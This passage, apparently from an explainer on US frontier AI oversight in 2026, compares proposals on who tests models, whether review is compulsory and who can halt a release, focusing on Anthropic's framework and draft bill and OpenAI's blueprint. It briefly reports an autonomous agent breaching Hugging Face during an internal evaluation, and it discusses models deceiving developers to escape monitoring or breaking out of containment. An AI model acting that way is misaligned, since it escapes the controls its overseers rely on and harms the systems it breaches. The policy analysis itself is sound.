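# Design choices for frontier AI oversight: who regulates, whether review is mandatory, and who can halt a release

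## The three design choices and the terms used for them

Frontier AI oversight means the rules and institutions through which people outside an AI company examine its most capable models and, in some designs, keep them off the market. The United States has not settled on those rules. In 2026 the heads of the leading developers asked for outside supervision, but in different forms. Their proposals and the competing bills in Congress differ on which institution oversees the models, whether it must examine a model before the public can use it, and whether anyone but the company can block a release or order work on a model to stop.

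### Frontier models and how they reach the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition doesn't require proof of danger. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so a rule that waited for such proof would come too late.

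A statute needs a measurable criterion, and legislators have mostly chosen proxies for scale. One is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Fortune (2024) gave 10^26 as the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, uses money instead. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that brought their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither figure measures danger, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed computation only as a first filter, since better data and new algorithms can also bring a model to the state of the art.

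A model can pass through five stages between the start of training and its widest distribution. The first stage, training, can take several months. Developers save copies of the model partway through, called checkpoints, to see how the run is going. An outside authority could step in at this stage by asking for notice of a large run, requiring a risk assessment or protection against theft before it starts, or testing the checkpoints.

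The next stage is internal use (or internal deployment), when the company's own staff use the model. Anderljung and colleagues thought this blurred the line between developing and deploying a model, and added that a company might never sell a model, only the inventions it made with it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast, which cited Roll Call. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered this breach.

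In the next stage, limited access, the developer opens the model to selected partners. Under the federal government's voluntary scheme, set out in an executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer can also decide to go no further. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, which Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, took as a reminder of how much depends on the discretion of a few executives.

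With general access, anyone can use the model through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer still controls the model, so it can add safeguards, turn users away or switch the model off. A government can also force the developer to cut off access. TechCentral reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls, and Anthropic disabled it worldwide overnight.

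Publishing a model's weights, its trained parameters, ends that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and no authority can recall it. Restricted sharing can also lead to publication. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. An outsider who wants to prevent the release of an open-weight model therefore has to act before the weights are published.

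### Overseer, review and halt

The possible overseers range from the company itself to the intelligence services. A developer can test its own models without outside oversight. An industry standards body would take over some of that testing, funded by the companies and supervised by the government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US securities brokers. Independent evaluators are outside organisations with technical staff, such as the non-profit METR, and some bills would have the government license or register them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, calls the licensed ones independent verification organisations (IVOs). The overseer could also be a civilian agency, such as the Commerce Department, or a security agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA).

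Moving along this scale makes the evaluator more independent of the company, but it also affects the expertise and resources available for testing. Hatheway observed that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to evaluate these systems, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government.

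Pre-release review can be absent, voluntary, compulsory but advisory, or compulsory with a pass mark. The phrase "mandatory testing" can mean either of the last two. Under compulsory advisory review, the developer must submit the model but may release it whatever the reviewers find. A pass mark keeps a failing model off the market, so someone must define failure in advance. That was beyond the state of the art in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues found that tests for dangerous capabilities were in their early stages and relied heavily on bespoke methods. Hassabis proposes phasing in a pass mark. Developers would first submit models voluntarily, and passing would become a condition of sale in the US market once the test protocol had been shown to work.

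Halt power is the legal authority to delay, block, restrict or withdraw a model, or to suspend its development. If no outsider has this power, the company alone decides whether to proceed. Fines make proceeding more expensive, but the company still decides. If a halt requires a court order, the government must persuade a judge first. Anthropic's draft federal bill takes this approach. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An agency order takes effect without a judge's prior approval.

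Licensing requires approval before a model can be released, whereas every other arrangement allows release unless somebody intervenes. An understaffed licensing authority can therefore delay a release by being slow. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make release depend in most cases on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but would let the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

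These choices are separable, so favouring compulsory review does not commit someone to a position on the veto. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would make federal testing compulsory but give the government no veto. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review by the NSA and other security offices that would not necessarily keep any model from the public, according to New York Times reporting cited by Hatheway. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a power to shut systems down after an incident but no review before release. The power to examine a model can also be separate from the power to halt it, as in Anthropic's draft, where private evaluators inspect and a judge decides.

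### CAISI and the law in December 2026

The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration reorganised it. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's statement at the relaunch, which complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the change in wording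 alters no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The abbreviation CAISI remains in common use.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The newer agreements provide for tests before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's tasks as unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, chiefly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with assessments of foreign models and help with voluntary industry standards. It lists no power to demand a model or stop a release. The same source describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government,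 a role that Hatheway contrasted with that of an independent evaluator.

CAISI also helps build the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI to see how models handle knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Officials can learn something about a model's safeguards from such results, but no rule sets consequences for them.

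As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for review, although some states have passed their own safety laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of 18 November, lists only bills and policy frameworks under frontier-model safety. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with a Republican still in the White House.

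The table places the existing agreements and four of the competing texts on the three scales.

| Text | Status | Overseer | Review | Halt | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | In operation, voluntary | Commerce Department | Voluntary | Company's own decision | NIST |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Compulsory; 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | MeriTalk |
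| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Commerce Department and independent auditors | Compulsory audits and safety assessments | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary against an imminent catastrophic risk | Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | Department of Homeland Security | None before release | Agency order to slow or shut down a system after an incident | Broadband Breakfast |
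| Anthropic's draft | Company draft, shared with Congress | Registered evaluators and the Commerce Department | Compulsory, at regular intervals | Court order | Baker Botts |

### From voluntary commitments to draft bills

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised internal and external security testing before release, some of it by independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased weights and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*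 (2023) called the promises "an important bridge to government action". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed to an accompanying document under which commitments that mentioned particular systems applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which excluded products already on sale.

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out the same month. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not imply that they or their employers endorsed every claim. The paper called self-regulation an important first step but doubted it would be enough. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. It weighed two main enforcement options. A supervisory authority could punish violations after the fact,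 with fines or, in egregious cases, exclusion from the market, or the government could require a licence.

A deployment licence would resemble the approval that a new drug needs before sale. Anderljung and colleagues worried that it would come too late for a stolen model or one the company was already using internally, so they also considered a licence to develop. As precedents, they cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights in the United States, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the government. They did not recommend licensing the systems of 2023 because they thought the burden could be excessive. They also warned that regulation could entrench large incumbents and that inexpert regulators could fall under the industry's influence. They took no position on which agency should hold these powers.

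California came closest to turning such ideas into law. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety tests of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would also have needed the means to carry out a prompt full shutdown, according to the bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. An April 2024 version also required a "positive safety determination" before training. Trade associations objected to that requirement in a May letter, which SIIA (2024) published, and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the matter.

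Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters opposing the bill, according to The Markup (2024), and OpenAI said it could "stifle innovation" (Axios, *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world*, 2024). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. So did a group of employees at leading AI companies, who said it was "feasible and appropriate" to test the most powerful models for severe harms (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

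Anthropic's position is harder to classify. The Nation (2024) reported that it first asked Wiener to move away from enforcement before any harm had occurred, a change he was reluctant to embrace fully. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of company lobbying, treats the letter as weaker support than many readers thought it was. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which The Hill quoted, he objected to the threshold because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

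Two years later, several developers say that voluntary commitments are not enough. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now proposes mandatory federal testing, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's plan within a day of its publication in July 2026. The reversal is only partial, because industry opponents of SB 1047 had already argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle the issue, and Hassabis's plan would begin as a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits.

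## Anthropic's proposal: compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases

On 10 June 2026, more than three months before the White House accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory rules in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that outside evaluators should test the most powerful models and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release on safety grounds. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay, and by October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill. The essay's proposal is the broadest of the three. The framework develops it into a range of options for legislators, and the draft bill adopts a narrow version.

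### Why Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough

Amodei first defended the company's earlier caution about regulation. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might act on its own in ways that threatened humanity. But nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. Anthropic had seen this happen with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. Amodei wrote that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the items that turn out to matter very little can consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list. A statute is harder to rewrite than a company's policy. He gave this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

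Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei saw disclosure as a way to gather evidence until legislators knew what to target, and he thinks they now do. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after. Under a disclosure law, the company still decides whether to release a model, even if the published results are alarming.

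He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He would prefer to model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pace of AI progress strengthens his case. In the four years before the essay, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and legislators who waited for a disaster to settle the argument would only then begin that process.

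Amodei gave another reason for binding rules in a second essay, on 30 November. He welcomed the White House accord but argued that even one company backing away from its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. This is probably the best argument for such rules, because it holds even if most developers are careful.

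The aviation comparison fits the danger of AI better than it fits the testing, because aircraft inspectors have long-established standards for what counts as a failure and AI evaluators don't. Amodei's own warning about rigid lists would apply to any passing standard that Congress wrote today. He also expects the comparison to stop fitting, perhaps soon, because the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. He thinks they might then need more aggressive rules than he proposes.

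### Which developers the framework covers and what they must publish

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) wrote mainly for the US federal government, would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget of more than $1 billion a year. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, but the financial test exempts small companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting the criteria. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and a threshold based on capabilities might then make more sense.

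The duties centre on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. Automated research counts only where it could accelerate or worsen the other three. Each covered developer would test its models for all four and publish a summary of the results. It would also have to produce these documents:

- **A safety framework**, which explains how the company evaluates each risk and decides whether to develop or deploy a model, and which names the executive responsible. The company would certify every year that it had followed the framework.
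- **A system card**, due when the company opens a model to general access, if the model is materially more capable in one of the risk areas than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The card describes the tests, their results and the model's behaviour.
- **A risk report**, at least every six months, covering every model that the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model that it uses internally. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards.
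- **An incident report** to the agency within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident.

Companies could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they would have to say what kind of information they had removed. Under Anthropic's proposal, someone who reads only the public risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.

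The definition of an incident is narrower. It covers the theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach, which came a month after the framework, might not have met any of these conditions.

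Developers would also have to protect their model weights and training systems against outside attackers and their own staff, and run regular penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses. Following the federal rules would not shield a company from lawsuits under state law.

### The independent evaluator

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people doing the work could have no major conflicts of interest. The developer would give them the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions about capabilities and safeguards.

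The evaluator would then publish a review of the latest risk report, judging whether it gave enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous and whether its redactions were justified. The evaluator would also state any disagreement with the company's main claims, especially its estimate of each risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential material but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them. This design partly avoids the problem of rigid lists, because the evaluator assesses the company's reasoning instead of applying a fixed test.

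Letting developers pick their own evaluators creates another problem, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies may look for the least demanding and most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to certify their independence. Governments could also license them, pay them from a common industry fund, or impose a waiting period on people who move between evaluators and developers. Random assignment would do the most to stop shopping because it takes the choice away from the company, but Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do it. Anthropic also wants the government to build its own evaluation capacity, which might eventually replace private evaluators.

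### What the government could block, and when

Anthropic would include three enforcement rules in any version of the law. Developers could not make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about their compliance. An agency could seek fines from a company that skipped an evaluation, published no safety framework or failed to report an incident. The fines would scale with global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Companies could not retaliate against employees who reported dangers.

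The power to stop a model comes under a separate heading, "possible approaches". An agency would examine the developer's documents and the evaluator's reviews, and could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access for a high-integrity evaluation.
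4. The developer's risk assessment, or the independent evaluation, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four risk areas, even with their safeguards active.

The agency could fine the developer for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks. It could also bar the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict access to models the public was already using.

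Anthropic then lists ways to limit these powers. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of ordering one. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could speed up the lawsuit or allow a temporary remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency might also have to hold all equally capable models to the same standard, without favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and evaluation record. A developer could challenge any remedy through expedited judicial review.

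A further limit would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a company and its evaluator both judged a model acceptably safe but government scientists disagreed, the agency could act only if it showed that the company had missed a required step, or that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge, but make the choice of evaluator decisive.

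The framework is therefore weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, and the framework has no equivalent certificate. A developer could publish a risk report in January and release a stronger model in March with a system card it wrote itself. The outside evaluator might not comment on that model until reviewing the July report. By then the question would be whether to restrict a product already in use, which is why the text refers to models "as deployed".

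Press coverage mostly followed the essay. Turan (2026), writing for the Anadolu news agency, reported that the government would block or reverse the release of models that "fail mandatory testing", but the framework sets no test that a model could fail. The framework's strongest version would let an agency bar a developer from further releases until it had corrected a violation, which would work much like a licence for a company already in breach. In the weakest version, the agency could only sue for fines, and the developer would keep control of every release. That version still fits Anthropic's recurring phrase, "block or deter", because a fine counts as a deterrent. Anthropic told legislators that they could choose their own mix of remedies and limits and start with a lighter approach.

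### The draft bill of October 2026

Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill on 16 October. Reuters and Bloomberg reported its main terms, in Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

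Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer and its models periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to alert the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask the court for a suspension. No other federal department, agency or officer could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

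Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found that the bill would require the department to present the court with a detailed case separate from the evaluator's conclusions. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

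The table compares the framework with the October draft, as Channel NewsAsia, Hashim and Anthropic's head of federal affairs described it.

| Point | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | Any of four violations, including missing reports or an unqualified evaluator | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Who imposes the block | The agency, with court enforcement as an optional limit | A federal judge, on the Commerce Department's application |
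| Effect of an evaluator's adverse finding | Sufficient ground for the agency to act | An alert to the department, which must then prove its own case |
| Control of evaluators | Certified independence, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Registration, with evaluators certifying themselves |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of who is covered, and possible agency rulemaking | No power for the department to set standards for evaluators or safe models |
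| Internal use | Covered by risk reports; no express power to halt it | A court may halt it |

The framework had already recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its casualty and damage figures, so the larger change in October was the requirement that the danger be imminent. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might be available for months before anyone tried to use it that way, and the department could struggle to call that risk imminent. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of "significant" risk would have been enough.

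On a few points the draft went further than the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, cited the power to halt internal use and a new duty to report a model that breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted his statement with a hostile commentary in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft was better on keeping auditors continuously employed and giving them access to information, but weaker on emergency powers and the agency's power to write rules. He still called the draft "pretty reasonable", in remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

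An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, called the bill weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. Cimino described the text as a translation of the framework for a small number of congressional offices, and said it left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law.

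He also conceded that the thresholds, which came from California law, probably needed another look. Mowshowitz responded that the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything under those thresholds. That isn't certain, because the trigger is a risk of harm rather than harm already done. Even so, the department would have had to persuade a judge that a breach that killed nobody pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

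Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised lawmakers it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models*, the company had also proposed, in a letter of 15 October, that California Governor Newsom let officials ask a court to block a model if tests showed a serious risk to society. In the same letter, Anthropic opposed mandatory kill switches that would shut down a whole system, preferring narrower measures such as stopping one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

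### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Critics of frontier regulation have long warned that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. As The Next Web noted in June, Anthropic drafted its proposal while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its answer to the charge of shutting out competitors is that a start-up would have no obligations until it had both trained a very large model and passed the revenue or spending test. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator. The proposal would also expose Anthropic to fines based on its global revenue.

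Safety advocates had a different complaint in October, that the draft was too easy on the companies it covered. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. Cimino replied that the power to halt models is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Readers can't determine the company's motives from the text, because the same clause can protect a developer from both vindictive and conscientious officials.

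The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer, and Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation yet exists. Its framework proposed that developers keep testing their own models while public money and common standards helped the profession grow. Six months is a short time to build such a profession. Bullock argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome inspection. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping and would soon propose requirements for evaluators.

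Amodei's essay of 30 November moved back towards stricter control. His outline for legislation would have government agencies or licensed third parties do the testing, InfoCom reported. It also calls for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies and for authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). He called it an early outline, so it doesn't yet show how a revised bill would define the government's burden of proof.

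Anthropic has particular reason to fear political misuse of a halt power. According to Quartz, the government put the company on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By the dates in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 came two days after the framework. Hashim read the October draft as Anthropic protecting itself after such treatment. Bullock wanted a stronger bill but accepted that someone who took safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

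Mowshowitz would have the government take the model down at once and let the company contest the order quickly in court afterward. He argued that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so a legal delay could do more harm than a wrongful suspension. The June framework had allowed for something similar, temporary remedies that would lapse without a court's approval. Cimino instead compared the October procedure to existing law on urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and said that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency.

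The draft may also give Anthropic less protection than its critics think. Cimino said the new procedure would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. If he is right, the Commerce Department would need a judge only when it used the new power, and could still restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June.

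## OpenAI's proposal: compulsory federal testing without a government veto

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for legislation, asks Congress to make federal testing compulsory for the most capable models but leave every release decision with the developer. It is dated 2 June, eight days before Anthropic published its framework. Anthropic's framework does not require the government to examine a model before release, but it would let an agency or a court stop one, a power OpenAI would give to neither.

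President Trump's executive order on voluntary testing is dated the same day as the blueprint. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said that week it would comply with the order. The company was therefore asking Congress for stricter rules than those it had just accepted.

### How the evaluation would work

The duty to submit models would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to evaluate them, not when the law passed. OpenAI wants Congress first to make CAISI a permanent institution with its own budget and statutory powers, a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The blueprint sets no date for the duty to begin and no test of CAISI's readiness.

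CAISI would then examine each of the most capable models before public release. It would assess what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the product as people would use it. CAISI could recommend mitigations, but OpenAI writes that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to disclose the findings and explain how it had responded.

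Suppose CAISI found that a model gave useful help with making a pathogen, and recommended a stricter filter on biology questions. The developer could install the filter or try a different safeguard. It could also release the model unchanged, as long as it disclosed the finding and its response. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the disclosure must come before the release, so the public might not learn of the disagreement until the model was already in use.

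OpenAI proposes a statutory deadline for the evaluation but doesn't specify its length. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, so that routine updates don't restart the process.

### Audits, incident reports and government purchasing

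OpenAI concedes that evaluating a model at a single point before release may not give the government enough visibility, so it proposes two further kinds of outside review. An independent auditor would check every year whether a large developer was complying with the law and its own safety framework. Organisations certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical assessments of security, internal monitoring and the powerful models that a company uses only in-house, and send their findings to CAISI. However, nobody would have to review a model before the company's staff began using it.

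The assessors' first priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. OpenAI thinks this may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade, because people could lose the ability to understand and steer the technology. Developers would share measurements of how much AI was speeding up their research. CAISI would develop common ways to measure this progress and advise the rest of government on whether more safeguards were needed.

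The blueprint would also have companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but the Hugging Face breach the following month involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In September OpenAI proposed a rule that fits that case better. A developer would have to promptly notify an affected organisation if a model under development or evaluation got around the organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential data. OpenAI was still working out which other incidents companies should report to the federal government.

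Government purchasing would add some commercial pressure. Federal agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and in sensitive settings they would also refuse to buy products that rely on unevaluated models. As OpenAI words it, the ban depends on whether an evaluation took place and doesn't mention the result. A developer could submit a model, reject every recommendation and still meet the condition, unless an agency added stricter terms. A model released because CAISI missed its deadline might not qualify, even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

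### The case for separating evaluation from approval

Speed is the most practical reason to withhold a veto, since OpenAI's deadline rule keeps an overworked agency from holding up a release by being slow. Delay can also harm security. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for a consistent federal testing process that would get capable models quickly to government, allies and the people who defend critical infrastructure. He was writing in July, when the government was already testing models for cyber risks but had not finished the testing rules.

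Government expertise is also scarce, and a new agency will make mistakes while it learns to test models. A developer can decline a safeguard that CAISI wrongly recommends and publish its reasons, but if CAISI wrongly vetoes a model, the public loses a useful product and the agency may lose the trust it needs from Congress and industry. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually and developers to remain free to consult other evaluators, so that no single institution becomes the gatekeeper.

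The arrangement also keeps responsibility with the developer, which knows its model best. Because the developer decides whether to release the model, it can't claim after a disaster that the government had approved it. OpenAI reinforces this by opposing blanket legal protection for companies that cause severe harm.

Officials could also use a veto to punish one company and favour another. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime. He worried more about the executive order, whose classified process could become a permit system in practice. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI's lobbying, also preferred CAISI to the NSA and found it hard to object to a time-limited evaluation that did not itself block anything.

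Later in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model over security concerns, with approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). This complicates the argument, because no federal law required developers to submit models for approval. The absence of a statutory veto evidently does not prevent political pressure on a release. A public evaluation with a deadline might make such a request harder to justify, but the blueprint would not forbid one. The fear of political misuse is also a reason to limit a veto, as with the court order in Anthropic's draft, and does not by itself show that the government should have no veto.

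### What would make a developer follow a recommendation

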